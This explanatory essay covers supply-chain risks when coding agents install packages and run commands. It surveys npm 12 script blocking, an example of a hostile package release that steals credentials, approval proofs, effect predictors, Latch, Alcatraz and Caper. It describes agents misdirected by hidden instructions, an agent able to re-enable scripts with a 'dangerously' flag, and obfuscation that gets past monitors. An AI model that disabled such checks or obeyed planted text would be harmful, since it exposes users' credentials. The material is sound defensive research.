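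npm 12 itself doesn't stop when it skips a script. ApostropheCMS warns that the install then looks fine although a compiled part may be missing, and the program fails later, when it starts or when the team deploys it. A developer who is in a hurry can restore the old behavior with a single option, which npm named `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* presents it as a stopgap. An agent whose job is to make the build work could find the same option in the documentation.

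### pnpm, Bun and pip

npm came late to this change. pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, according to a blog post by Stéphane Robert. Bun, a newer tool that both installs packages and runs JavaScript, also blocks them, but Nesbitt (2026), in *Install script allowlists*, notes that it comes with a built-in list of well-known packages whose scripts it runs anyway, if they come from the npm registry. Once a project makes a list of its own, Bun ignores the built-in one.

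pip's counterpart is the option to accept only wheels. If the newest release of a package has no suitable wheel, pip then picks an older release that has one, or fails.

| Tool | Does a dependency's code run during installation? | How to allow it | Does the permission cover later versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 11 | Yes; recent editions list unreviewed scripts | No permission needed | Not applicable |
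| npm 12 | No | Approve the package in the project | Only if the entry leaves out the version |
| pnpm | No | List the package in the project's settings | Yes, unless the entry names versions |
| Bun | Only for packages on the built-in list | Add the package to the project's trusted list | Yes |
| pip, default | Yes, when it builds from source | No permission needed | Not applicable |
| pip, wheels only | No | Exempt the package by name | Yes |

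Bun's built-in list is convenient, but it means someone else has already decided for the user which packages can run install scripts. An attacker who took over a package on that list could run a script on the machines of people who had never approved any.

pnpm also adds a delay. Since April 2026, Robert reports, it has by default waited 24 hours before it installs a new release. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, now waits three days, with an exception for security fixes. Either delay would have kept users away from both bad axios releases, which npm removed within hours. It would have done less about the unregistered names, because an attacker can claim a name, publish something and simply wait a few days for the first agent to arrive.

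Other changes make it harder to publish a malicious release. npm now offers maintainers "staged publishing", in which a new release becomes public only after a person confirms it with a second login factor. A worm that has stolen a publishing key can't get past that step by itself. Staged publishing is optional, but GitHub says that around January 2027 npm will stop accepting direct releases from keys that skip the second factor.

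### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

Microsoft made a similar change to Office in 2022, and security companies have measured how attackers responded. Before the change, someone who opened a Word or Excel file with macros saw a yellow bar with a message that Office had disabled them and an "Enable Content" button that ran them with one click. The label did not describe what the macros would do, and the word "content" suggested that part of the document was missing. Attackers exploited this by filling the page with a fake notice that the document was protected and that the reader had to click the button to see it.

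In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet. Windows marks such files when a browser or email program saves them. If Office finds the mark, it now shows a red bar with a link to an explanation and no button to run the macros. To run them, a user has to save the file, open its properties and remove the block, or have an administrator declare the file's location trusted. Microsoft began the rollout that spring, paused it in July after users complained, and resumed it later that month.

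Between October 2021 and June 2022, the email security company Proofpoint saw the use of macros in malicious attachments fall by about 66%, while campaigns that used Windows shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175%. Disk images appealed to attackers because the files inside them did not carry the internet mark, so the block didn't apply. Microsoft later fixed this.

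Most of this shift happened before the block reached ordinary users. Attackers seem to have prepared for it after the announcement, which suggests they expected it to work. Microsoft had also announced limits on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021, so the February decision may not have caused the whole drop. Proofpoint counted attack campaigns, so its numbers don't show whether fewer people were infected.

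Some attackers who target package registries had moved away from install scripts before npm 12. Socket found 37 malicious Python wheels from the Miasma campaign that ran their code through Python's startup files. The effect of npm 12 is hard to measure so far because it is five months old and many machines still run npm 11.

The comparison with Office has a limit. Most people who receive a Word file want to read it, and they can still do that with its macros blocked. But developers install a software package to use its code, so a developer who installs a faster parser will eventually have to run it.

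### The parser with its script blocked

If somebody had removed the name-only entry for @example/parser from the project before the agent proposed the install, npm 12 would download the hostile release, skip its script and list the package for review. The credential file would be safe for the moment, but the parser wouldn't work, because the same script compiles its C++ code.

The axios attack would have gone better for the defenders under npm 12, which would have skipped the malicious script. The script was in `plain-crypto-js`, a package that nobody had heard of or approved. Because axios worked without the package, most users would have had no reason to allow its script.

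But that attacker controlled axios itself, and could have put the malicious code in the library's main file. The attacker in the parser example could do the same, and the hostile release would then need no install script of its own for the theft. The attacker could publish the C++ part already compiled, as npm encourages, and the code that steals the credentials would run when a program imports the parser. npm warned in 2016 that a malicious package could still do harm once somebody loaded it. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* makes the same point about the new version, which removes only one of the moments when a package's code can run.

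When a coding agent does the work, those other moments come quickly. To check whether the parser is faster, the agent in the example edits the service to import the new library and runs `npm test`, perhaps a minute after the install. The tests load the parser, which reads the credential file with the developer's access. If the project already allows `npm test`, the developer doesn't see an approval request.

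Blocking the script is still worthwhile. An install can run the scripts of every package it brings in, including many that the program never loads on that machine. Build servers often install packages in one step and use their publishing keys in another, so a malicious install script may steal keys that the finished program never has access to. The block also forces an attacker to wait for somebody to run the code, during which a scanner may find the malicious release and npm may remove it. The wait is very short if an agent tests its work straight away.

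The parser's original release needs its install script to compile its code, so when npm skips the script, the compiled part is missing and the tests fail. The agent reads the error, finds the parser on npm's list of skipped scripts and asks to run `npm install-scripts approve @example/parser`. This request comes at a better time than the first one, because npm has now chosen a release and the script is on the disk, where the developer could open it. By default, the approval would also cover only that version. But the prompt again shows a short, sensible command naming the package, and it would look the same if the script on the disk were the hostile one.

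## Why the text of a command is not enough to decide on

The developer in the parser example cannot tell from either request which release is involved. Zhang and colleagues generalize this observation in a four-line proof about any approver who sees only the command. The proof is worth going through even though the result may seem obvious, because it is easy to read too much into the result and because the proof's main assumption determines which remedies can work.

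### What it would take to cover a command

The proof starts from the record of an approval, which holds the approver's answer and the information available for the decision, such as the command and any effects listed with it. This record is final before the command starts. Logs of the run may go next to the record afterwards, but they don't count as something the approver knew.

Zhang and colleagues compare this record with every run the command could lead to, which they call its execution closure. Four things determine the closure: the command, the project files the tool takes its instructions from, the state of the machine at the start, and the tool's rules for turning those files into actions. For `npm run build`, the files include `package.json` and the script it points to. The closure includes whatever child processes do and whatever happens before a run crashes. If a script can behave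 differently from run to run, the closure includes each possible behavior. The closure ends where the work ends or where the command reaches another approval request.

An approval covers the command if the record lists every effect of every run in the closure:

`effects(run) ⊆ effects in the record, for every run in the closure`

The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. The right side can contain more, so the record may list effects that never occur. A record of "may do anything" would cover every command but be useless. A single run with an unlisted effect shows that the condition fails, but a run without one doesn't prove that it holds. For example, a script that contacts a server only on Fridays would pass a test on any other day.

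In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes: starting a process, working with files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container and using an MCP tool. These classes are too coarse to distinguish the parser's two releases. For either release, npm downloads the package, starts the compiler and writes the compiled files, so both have network, process and file effects. A record listing those three classes would satisfy the condition for the hostile release too, and the developer would still lose the credentials. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes leave out destinations, file paths and credentials. The proof works equally well with a finer list, such as one that names each server and each file.

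### The proof, with two build scripts

Suppose a policy states which decision would be right for someone who knew a run's effects. The actual decision comes from a rule that has only the information available beforehand. The rule can be a person, a lookup table or an AI model, and it may decide partly at random. Now take two cases in which the rule receives exactly the same information but the policy requires different decisions. No rule can be certain to get both right:

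1. The rule's decision depends only on its information. Since the information is the same, the probability of each possible decision is the same in both cases.
2. Call the decision required in one case A and the decision required in the other B. Let *a* be the probability that the rule picks A, and *b* the probability that it picks B.
3. The rule makes only one decision at a time, so *a* + *b* is at most 1.
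4. To be certain of getting both cases right, the rule would need *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which adds up to 2. That is impossible.

The researchers ran `npm run build` in two small projects that differ only in a script called `build.js`. The script writes a file in both projects, but in one it also makes a network request. Their policy permits processes and file writes but forbids network use, so the right decision is to allow the build that only writes a file and deny the one that also uses the network.

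Suppose a rule is based only on the text `npm run build`. If it always allows the command, it is right about the first copy and wrong about the second. If it always denies the command, it is wrong about the first. If it allows the command 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of being right about the first copy and a 30% chance of being right about the second. Randomness can shift the errors from one case to the other but can't remove them. More intelligence doesn't help either, because even an expert who has read a thousand build scripts would apply the same knowledge to the same text in both cases.

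The proof applies only when everything that could influence the decision, not just the command text, is identical for both requests. If a malware scanner had flagged the hostile parser release and the prompt displayed the warning, the two requests would differ and the proof would no longer apply. It also doesn't apply if the approver can see `build.js`. In the researchers' test, a rule that took the project's files into account allowed the first build and denied the second. The rule used a program the researchers had written to predict a command's effects.

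Most releases of most packages contain no malicious code, so a developer who approves every install will be right nearly every time, and the proof doesn't show otherwise. But that record offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose a package the developer would normally approve.

Zhang and colleagues list four remaining options when nobody can tell the two cases apart beforehand: assume the effects of both, ask again, refuse, or contain the command. With the two builds, refusing prevents the network request but also blocks the harmless build. Asking again helps only if somebody has learned something since the first prompt, for example by opening `build.js` or running the command in a copy of the project.

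Containment avoids the choice. If the operating system blocks the network for both builds, the harmless one finishes, and the other writes its file but fails to reach the server. The policy holds for both builds, even though nobody knew which was harmless. Containment would be less convenient if the policy allowed some network requests and the build needed one of them, because somebody would then have to specify which requests to allow.

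### How often approvals left something out

The proof needs only one pair of cases, which the researchers built for the purpose. To see how often approvals omit effects in practice, they compared 111 approvals with what the commands then did. Sixty came from test projects they wrote, 40 from running a shared set of tests in several coding agents, and 11 from public projects such as webpack, Flask and ripgrep.

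In 40 of the 111 pairs, the approval itself left out at least one class of effect that occurred. Taking into account general knowledge of the command, such as the fact that installing packages writes files, reduced the number of pairs with a missed class to 17. Also taking into account the project's own files reduced it to 13.

| What ran the code | Approvals compared | Missed an effect, going by the approval alone | With general knowledge of the command | With project files added |
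|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm scripts | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Python source builds | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cargo build scripts | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP servers | 14 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Shell commands that start others | 13 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Editor tasks | 13 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Git hooks | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Test files | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Docker builds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

General knowledge was enough to fill every gap for Python and Cargo builds, because a build almost always writes files. It didn't fill any for MCP servers, because knowing that a call uses an MCP tool isn't enough to tell whether the tool runs locally or contacts a server.

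For the 11 runs on public projects, the three counts were 10, 2 and 0. Eight of the ten runs in the first count were builds and installs, like the Vite one, that wrote files or produced a container image, as expected. The other two were the calls to the remote documentation tool.

All 13 gaps that remained with project files added came from the researchers' own test projects. Public projects may be easier to read, or the 11 runs on them may be too few to include a difficult one. None of those 11 runs involved an attacker trying to hide something.

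The counts also depend on what the researchers regarded as an effect. They counted changing an environment setting but not reading one, so a script that only copied a password out of an environment variable would have had no environment effect. Under these rules, the 40 runs of shared tests had no gaps. The researchers used those runs to check that their way of capturing approvals in different agents didn't itself create gaps.

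Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard for proving that a real approval had violated the coverage condition. They required evidence that a person or system had allowed that exact command, that the record had fixed the relevant files and starting state beforehand, and that the observed effects came from that run. Eight of the 40 gaps had evidence of permission, and none met the full standard. The study therefore found 40 approvals whose content omitted an effect, but did not prove a violation in any of them. Even a proven violation would be an authorization failure only if the missing effect would have changed the decision.

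### Why checking the arguments doesn't close the gap

Some newer systems examine the arguments of a tool call in much more detail than an ordinary approval prompt does, which works well when the arguments determine the effect. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but a hidden instruction in another document makes the agent propose the same payment to a different account. A rule that allows the payment tool would let this payment through. ToolFence compares the recipient with the source the user named and blocks the payment.

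In one test that combined attacks through tool results and the agent's stored memory, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 24.0% when the argument check was removed.

The arguments in `npm install @example/parser` are correct, because they name the package the developer wants. ToolFence gives each tool an effect label, such as reading, payment or deletion, and keeps the labels in a reviewed list that an attacker can't edit. A language model assigns each label from the tool's description and argument format. These are the same for an install tool whichever release it fetches, so its label is the same too.

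*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing an agent's permissions, for instance that it may send the public part of a report to Alice once. A program checks each call against those permissions, and the researchers proved important properties of that program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of the conditions they list is that tools "must perform only declared effects". When they broke this condition by registering a batch tool with fewer effects than it really had, the checker allowed an undeclared deletion. The proofs remain valid, but they cover only declared effects, so they don't rule out such a deletion.

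A third system, *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds a check after the call to verify that the tool ran with the authorized arguments and that the result meets conditions set beforehand. No attack succeeded in the 949 cases taken from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests that use hidden instructions to misdirect an agent. *TraceGrant* assumes that the attacker cannot change the list of approved tools or bypass the point where the system checks calls. If the agent installed the hostile parser, a check that the package is present and works would still pass.

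Probably no declaration of the effects of `npm install` can be both honest and useful. With install scripts permitted and no sandbox, the command can do anything the user can do. If the declaration says so, any policy that forbids anything must refuse every install. If it lists only what installs normally do, it will be wrong about a harmful install. Systems that rely on such declarations were designed mainly for a different problem, which is stopping hidden instructions from steering an agent into bad calls.

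### What somebody could find out beforehand

How much an approver could learn about the code depends on where it is when the request arrives. It may already be on the disk, it may be in a registry with its exact contents fixed by a hash, or a server may choose it while the command runs.

With `npm run build`, the code is already on the disk. The two copies differ in `build.js`, which anyone can open, but the approval prompt doesn't include its contents. A better approval would cover the files the command uses and expire if any of them changed.

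Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how much an approval misses if it is tied to only one file. He examined the histories of 20 public repositories, each with a file that somebody might be asked to approve, such as a list of deployment steps, and other files that the resulting run also reads. Of the 542 commits that changed at least one file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. Without one repository that contributed 130 of the 296, the share was still 43.6%. These were all ordinary changes by developers. A standing permission for a command is weaker still, because it matches only the command's text and remains in force even when the files change.

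In a local copy of one repository, Hossen edited one line in a settings file that the approved policy file depends on. This lowered the number of people who had to approve a high-risk change from one to none. A check of the policy file alone did not detect the edit, because that file had not changed.

Tying an approval to all the files would have meant asking for approval again after about one commit in ten, which seems bearable. Deciding which files belong on the list is harder. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, using models from earlier in 2026. In 59 of 62 attempts, they included every file he had identified by hand. But for one cloud deployment, 16 attempts produced five different lists, and two of those attempts left out all 42 files that define what the deployment creates. The records from those two attempts looked no different from the good ones. Hossen concludes that the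 list should come from the build tool or a reviewed file in the project, with the agent's version as a suggestion.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security flaws, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a script, path, setting or policy had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover.

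Keeping the files fixed only makes it possible for the approver to know what the command will do. Somebody still has to read a build script and work out its effects, which can be difficult even if its author isn't trying to hide anything.

Similarly, if a lockfile contains an entry for @example/parser, the hash in that entry identifies one exact release in the registry before npm downloads it. The honest and hostile releases have different hashes, so an approval request that included the hash would differ between them. A developer could not tell from the hash alone which release steals credentials. The hash becomes useful when somebody has already examined that release, because their verdict then applies to every machine that installs the same bytes.

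The command text usually doesn't contain the hash. A command that installs from the lockfile looks the same before and after somebody edits that file, so the approval has to cover the lockfile as well. The newly proposed parser has no lockfile entry yet, but npm can choose the versions and write them to the lockfile without installing anything. An agent could do that first and then ask to install that exact release, which a scanner or a colleague could check.

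A hash covers only the package's own contents. Cypress's install script, for example, downloads the main application separately, and the malicious dependency in the axios attack fetched its trojan from a server. A reviewer can see that such a script will download something, and perhaps from where. But unless the script also checks the download's hash, whoever runs the server can decide what to send when the request arrives, and can even send a harmless file to a reviewer and a different one to everybody else.

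The same uncertainty applies to a remote MCP server. In the documentation-tool case, the configuration file was enough to complete a list of effect classes, but it couldn't show what the server would do with the request. Tools that update themselves have a related problem. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Prompt Injection* that a user who confirms a call authorizes it without verifying the code behind it, which an update may have changed.

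When a server determines during the run what a command will do, nothing read beforehand can show whether the command is safe, and the proof applies in full. The choices are to refuse, to wait until the code has arrived and ask again, or to limit what the code can do. If the code runs on the developer's machine, the operating system can still keep it away from the credential file. If it runs on somebody else's server, the developer can only limit what the agent sends there.

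## Predicting a command's effects before it runs

If the code behind a command is already on the disk, a program can read it and list its likely effects before the approver decides. Zhang and colleagues built a predictor that does this. It could tell the two copies of `npm run build` apart because it read `build.js` as well as the command. They also tried it on public projects it hadn't seen.

### From project files to a list of effects

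The predictor starts with the usual effects of that kind of command. It then reads the files the tool will take its instructions from, such as `package.json` for npm, `pyproject.toml` for Python builds, and `Cargo.toml` and `build.rs` for Rust. It also reads Dockerfiles, editor tasks, Git hooks and MCP configurations. If one of these files refers to a script, the predictor reads the script too, but it never runs any of this code.

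Next, it translates what it found into the six effect classes and adds any that are missing from the list. In the build example, `package.json` leads to `build.js`, where a call to JavaScript's `fetch` function adds network use. In a speed test, at least 95% of the predictions for each project took less than 0.17 seconds.

Before anyone approves or rejects the command, the program saves the prediction together with the command, the version of its rules and a hash of each file it read. An auditor can later compare what the approver knew with what the command did.

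Zhang and colleagues also connected the predictor to Claude Code, which can run a hook before each tool call. The hook requested approval for `npm run build`. Nobody was there to answer, so Claude Code refused the command, and the project's files did not change. This was a single run, but it shows that an existing approval system can use a prediction.

### The test on 18 projects

The first version of the predictor got the exact set of effects right for only two of 12 workflows from nine public repositories. The researchers used its errors to write a second version. They froze that version and all its predictions before running any of the projects in the final test, so they couldn't adjust a prediction to fit the result.

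The final test had 18 workflows from 18 new repositories. Each of nine mechanisms, such as npm scripts and Git hooks, had one workflow in which the researchers expected it to matter and one low-risk workflow for comparison. One workflow failed during setup, which left 17 to score. Four of these crashed partway through but had already produced enough evidence to score.

The scores use two measures. Recall is the share of the actual effects that the predictor listed, and precision is the share of the listed effects that actually occurred:

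`recall = effects both predicted and observed / effects observed`

`precision = effects both predicted and observed / effects predicted`

For example, general knowledge of package installs suggests that the Vite installation would involve processes, file changes and network use, but the run involved only processes and file changes. The prediction has a recall of 1 (2/2) and a precision of 2/3.

| | Command only | Command and project files |
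|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.770 | 0.926 |
| Average precision | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Workflows with exactly the right effects | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missed in total | 10 | 3 |

Reading the project files removed seven of the ten omissions without lowering the average precision. The three that remained were all file changes. The predictor missed no network use, which is encouraging because stolen data usually leaves over the network. But 17 workflows is a small sample, and the test didn't measure changes to environment settings. It also used ordinary public projects, whose authors had no reason to hide anything from a predictor.

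Even a predictor with a perfect score couldn't distinguish the two releases of @example/parser, because the six classes are too coarse. A useful predictor would have to identify the credential file and the outside server, which is harder than detecting that a script opens a file.

### The price in extra approvals

Zhang and colleagues turned predictions into decisions with a rule chosen in advance. It requires another approval if the project files show that the command will start other code, or if the predictor adds an effect or produces a warning. Under this rule, 17 of the 18 workflows needed another approval. In nine of the 17 that ran, nothing happened beyond the effects already expected from the command.

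The researchers then replayed the same predictions under other rules:

| When to request another approval | Requests, out of 18 workflows | Requests where no new effect occurred, out of 17 | Requests in the 7 cases where the command-only list had missed an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command starts other code, or there is an added effect or a warning | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| There is an added effect or a warning | 7 | 2 | 5 |
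| The same, or the predictor expects network use | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule looks like a good tradeoff because it makes ten fewer requests and misses only two cases. In those two cases, the predictor had added nothing to the command's usual effects, so the rule didn't request approval. The stricter rule did send both to an approver, but the list would still have lacked the effect that the command-only list had missed, so a person would have been interrupted without learning about it.

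These figures don't show how often a developer would see a prompt in a normal working day. The researchers picked workflows that involve build scripts, hooks and similar mechanisms, but an agent also runs many simpler commands. They also tried the looser rules after seeing the results, so those rules might do worse on new projects.

Predicting too many effects can't create a coverage gap, but someone has to deal with the extra entries. In the Vite case, a policy against network use would have blocked an install that made no network requests. If a predictor lists every possible effect in uncertain cases, the approver has to refuse a lot of harmless code or get used to approving alarming lists.

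### What a predictor cannot work out

Zhang and colleagues rewrote the networked version of `build.js` in five ways and ran the predictor on each. The system blocked three and wrongly allowed two, which then made their network requests. Five scripts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but an attacker with a copy of the predictor could keep rewriting a script in private until one version passed.

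Better rules would catch some of these scripts, but no set of rules can be complete. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it has a particular behavior, unless all programs have that behavior or none do. This is Rice's theorem. A short argument shows why it applies to network use:

1. Suppose a perfect predictor could tell whether any given script will ever contact a server.
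2. Take any calculation, and write a script that performs it and contacts a server when it finishes.
3. The script contacts the server only if the calculation finishes, so the predictor would also reveal whether any calculation ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

Every predictor must therefore sometimes miss an effect, list one that can't occur, or give no answer. The theorem doesn't prevent accurate predictions for ordinary scripts, most of which are short and do the same few things. It matters more with hostile code, because the author can deliberately write a difficult case.

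In practice, an attacker can hinder prediction simply by obfuscating the code, which means making it hard to read on purpose, for instance by assembling a server's name from fragments while the script runs. Compiled programs are hard to analyze even when nobody is hiding anything. *Model-Carrying Code* (2003), by Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, says that analyzing code without running it was practical only with the source, whereas users typically receive the compiled version.

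A command can create a file and then execute it, so a predictor can't read that code before the command runs. Wyss, Wittman and colleagues (2022), in *Wolf at the Door*, studied install scripts across all available versions of npm packages and found 3,235 that did this. In the cases they checked by hand, the script had usually compiled or downloaded a program and ran it to check that it started, so a predictor can't treat this pattern as a sign of malware.

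The parser's install script also creates a program by compiling C++ code. A cautious predictor might report that the script could read any file the user can read. That would cover the theft in the hostile release, but the honest release would get the same warning.

### Making sure the inspected code is what runs

A prediction is useful only if the code stays the same until it runs. The program can rehash project files just before launch and cancel the approval if any have changed. For a package, the lockfile can serve the same purpose, because npm hashes the downloaded archive and stops if the result differs from the hash in the lockfile.

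An agent could use this to add the parser in stages:

1. It has npm choose a release and write the lockfile entry without installing anything.
2. The predictor downloads that archive, checks its hash and reads the install script without running it.
3. The approver sees the prediction, and the record of the decision includes the hash.
4. npm installs the package from the lockfile and checks the hash again.

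If the attacker publishes the hostile release after the second step, `npm ci` still installs the release that the predictor read, because it follows the lockfile and fails if the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`. `npm install` may update the lockfile, so it might not install that release. The approval also has to cover the lockfile entries for the parser's own dependencies, because any of them could contain an install script that runs if the project allows it.

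A version number alone gives less protection than a hash. Wiz's *Practical Package Security* notes that some references, such as version tags, can later point to different code. It also recommends waiting before installing new releases and estimates that a seven-day delay would have prevented more than 90% of recent attacks. A team can combine the two measures by waiting while others examine a release, then using the hash to install exactly that release.

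Recording a hash helps only if a program compares it with the code before it runs. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that four widely used coding agents had not checked that the plugins they installed matched their pinned versions.

An install script may download a second program, as Cypress's does. Even a correct check doesn't cover that program unless the script also checks its hash, and somebody would then have to inspect the second program as well.

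### Declared behavior that the user's system enforces

A wrong prediction does less harm if the computer stops a program as soon as it departs from the prediction. *Model-carrying code (MCC)* (Sekar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2001) proposed a way to do this for downloaded software, and Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues built it two years later. The producer supplies a model of the program's behavior along with the program. The user's system compares the model with the user's policy and then makes the program keep to the model.

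The producer creates the model by running the program through its tests and recording its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a server. Software turns the recording into a diagram of which calls can follow which. The diagram also includes file names and relationships between calls, for example that the program writes its output to the file it opened earlier.

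The user's protection depends on two conditions:

`behavior(model) ⊆ behavior(policy)`

`behavior(program) ⊆ behavior(model)`

If both conditions hold, the program can't do anything the policy forbids. A computer can check the first condition before the program starts, because the model and the policy are both much simpler than the program. The second can rarely be proved for compiled code, so the user's system enforces it by checking each system call and stopping the program if a call doesn't fit the model. The user doesn't have to trust the producer, since a false model only gets the program stopped.

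A model built from tests can miss legitimate but rare behavior, and the system would then stop a harmless program. A model derived from careful analysis of the source code would include everything the program can do, but also things it never does, and those would cause false alarms. Sekar and colleagues used tests and argued that producers usually have good ones.

The researchers tried the system on a PDF viewer, an instant messenger and a program that analyzes web server logs. The PDF viewer's model met a strict policy at once. The log analyzer's model didn't, because the program creates two folders and many files. The checker summarized all these conflicts in one report, so the user could change the policy once. The researchers estimate that a system that asked about each file would have produced close to 100 prompts, and in their experience users give up after about three. Checking a model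 took less than two milliseconds, and enforcing it slowed the programs by 2.4% to 30%. None of the three programs was malicious, so the trial didn't test how well the method withstands an attacker.

A policy can also depend on the order of events. The log analyzer's policy allowed network connections only until the program had opened a sensitive file.

Model-carrying code would block the theft in the parser example, provided the user's policy protects credential files. An accurate model of the install script would list reading the package's source, running the compiler and writing the result. If the attacker kept that model, the user's system would stop the script when it tried to open the credential file. If the attacker published a new model that included the theft, the checker would detect the conflict with the user's policy before the script ran.

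They also depend on package maintainers supplying models. A later proposal for npm, *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021), would require less work from maintainers, who would choose from a short list of permissions for the system to enforce. Developers would accept these permissions once, then again only if an update changed them. According to the proposal, such changes are rare and suspicious, especially in small updates, so a parser that suddenly requested network access would stand out.

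### Latch

Wyss and colleagues designed Latch, a system for npm install scripts that doesn't need help from package authors. Latch runs each package's install script in an isolated container, records the system calls, and uses them to produce a manifest of what the script did. It stores the manifest under the package's name and version. When a user wants to install that version, Latch checks the manifest against the user's policy before any script runs. The manifest serves as a prediction for the user, although it records an earlier run on another machine.

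The researchers ran all 385,798 install scripts they could find on npm, including those in old versions of packages. About 27% of the scripts connected to a remote server, and 29% read a file the researchers considered sensitive. Many of these reads were probably harmless, since the sensitive files included `/etc/passwd`, which programs often read to look up the current user's name. So neither effect alone is good evidence of an attack.

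They tested two policies. The strict one, meant for cautious developers, forbids install scripts from writing files or using the network. The looser one, meant for the people who run the registry, uses rules learned from packages known to be harmless or malicious.

| | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious packages blocked | 102 of 102 | 101 of 102 |
| Packages with unwanted but not clearly malicious behavior blocked | 18 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
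| Share of all npm package versions blocked | 1.5% | 0.013% |
| Estimated share of installs interrupted | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The looser policy's score on malicious packages is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they derived its rules from the same 102 packages. The strict policy's 1.5% can also mislead, because most npm packages have no install script and so can't violate the policy. Among the latest package versions that do have one, the policy blocked 16,271 of 36,438, or about 45%.

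The strict policy also exposed a malicious package that npm had missed. Its install script restarted the computer without warning, so the user would lose any unsaved work. npm removed the package after the researchers reported it. Other packages broke the policy through simple mistakes, such as trying to delete a folder named `build` at the top level of the disk instead of the one inside the package.

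A script may behave differently on the user's machine than it did in the container, perhaps because it waits for a certain date, so Latch can also enforce the policy during installation through AppArmor, a Linux security feature that limits what a program can do. AppArmor blocked every script that the manifest check had blocked, and slowed installation scripts by less than 1% on average. It also blocked 6.2% of the scripts that the manifest check had allowed. In a sample of 50 of these, 28 were blocked because AppArmor couldn't distinguish between kinds of network connection as finely as Latch's own rules do. Most of the rest had crashed during the first run.

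Latch's strict policy would block both releases of @example/parser, because compiling the C++ code writes files. The developer would need a policy that lets the script write inside the package's folder but not read credentials. The honest release would pass under that policy. The hostile one would fail the manifest check if it tried to open the credential file in the container. If it tried only on the developer's machine, AppArmor would stop it.

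*You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) criticizes Latch for leaving users to write a good policy and for protecting them only during installation, even though research suggested that more than 40% of software supply chain attacks start later, when the program runs. Latch would therefore not stop a parser release that steals the credentials only when `npm test` loads it.

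## Running the command in a copy and approving the result

Latch runs an install script twice, first in a test container and then on the user's machine, where the script may behave differently. Other systems run the command only once, in a copy of the user's files, and make the result permanent if someone approves it. The approver judges what the command did and doesn't have to predict it from the code.

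### Play and rewind

*Isolated Program Execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) presented a Linux tool called Alcatraz. When an untrusted program tries to change a file, Alcatraz copies the file to a separate area and lets the program change the copy. The program then reads the changed copy, while all other programs still read the original. When the untrusted program finishes, the user gets a summary of the modified files, can open them with ordinary tools, and then commits or discards the changes.

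Alcatraz lets the user run a program and then decide whether the result is acceptable, whereas model-carrying code, Sekar's other project from those years, needed a policy before the program could run. Stony Brook University's *Alcatraz* page suggests using Alcatraz to try out new software before installing it properly.

Alcatraz protects files from changes, but it doesn't keep them secret. Liang, Sun and colleagues explain in *Alcatraz*, a later and fuller account, that isolated programs can read the real system, which is why most of them work normally. The hostile parser's script could therefore open the credential file. To stop the theft, Alcatraz would have to block the connection to the attacker's server. It allows network access only to destinations that somebody has configured and a few basic services.

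The first version of Alcatraz roughly doubled a program's running time. A second version, built into the operating system's kernel, typically added less than 10%.

### How Caper decides on a command

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, applied this idea to coding agents. Their system, Caper, handles each terminal command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
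2. It runs the command there and records its system calls. It holds back the command's output, so the agent doesn't see anything yet.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of the command's effects.
4. A language model compares these effects with the user's task and decides whether to allow or block the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

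The third step is necessary because a typical command produces tens of kilobytes of system calls, mostly for routine tasks such as loading libraries. Caper keeps lasting file changes, network attempts, reads of credential files, and output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. For output and network attempts, it also lists files that the same process had read earlier, because the process might be printing or sending their contents. It never copies the secrets themselves. In the researchers' main test, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording.

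In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a dependency check that came with the project. The script read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, printed 165 bytes and tried to contact outside servers. The attempts failed because the container had no network. The approving model blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need to do any of this.

The approving model also receives the conversation and the command. It is instructed to consider several questions separately, including whether the effects fit the task, whether the command touched credentials or security settings, and whether it left behind anything that will run later. It is also instructed not to obey text it finds in files or output, because a hostile script could print a message addressed to the approver.

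### The parser under Caper

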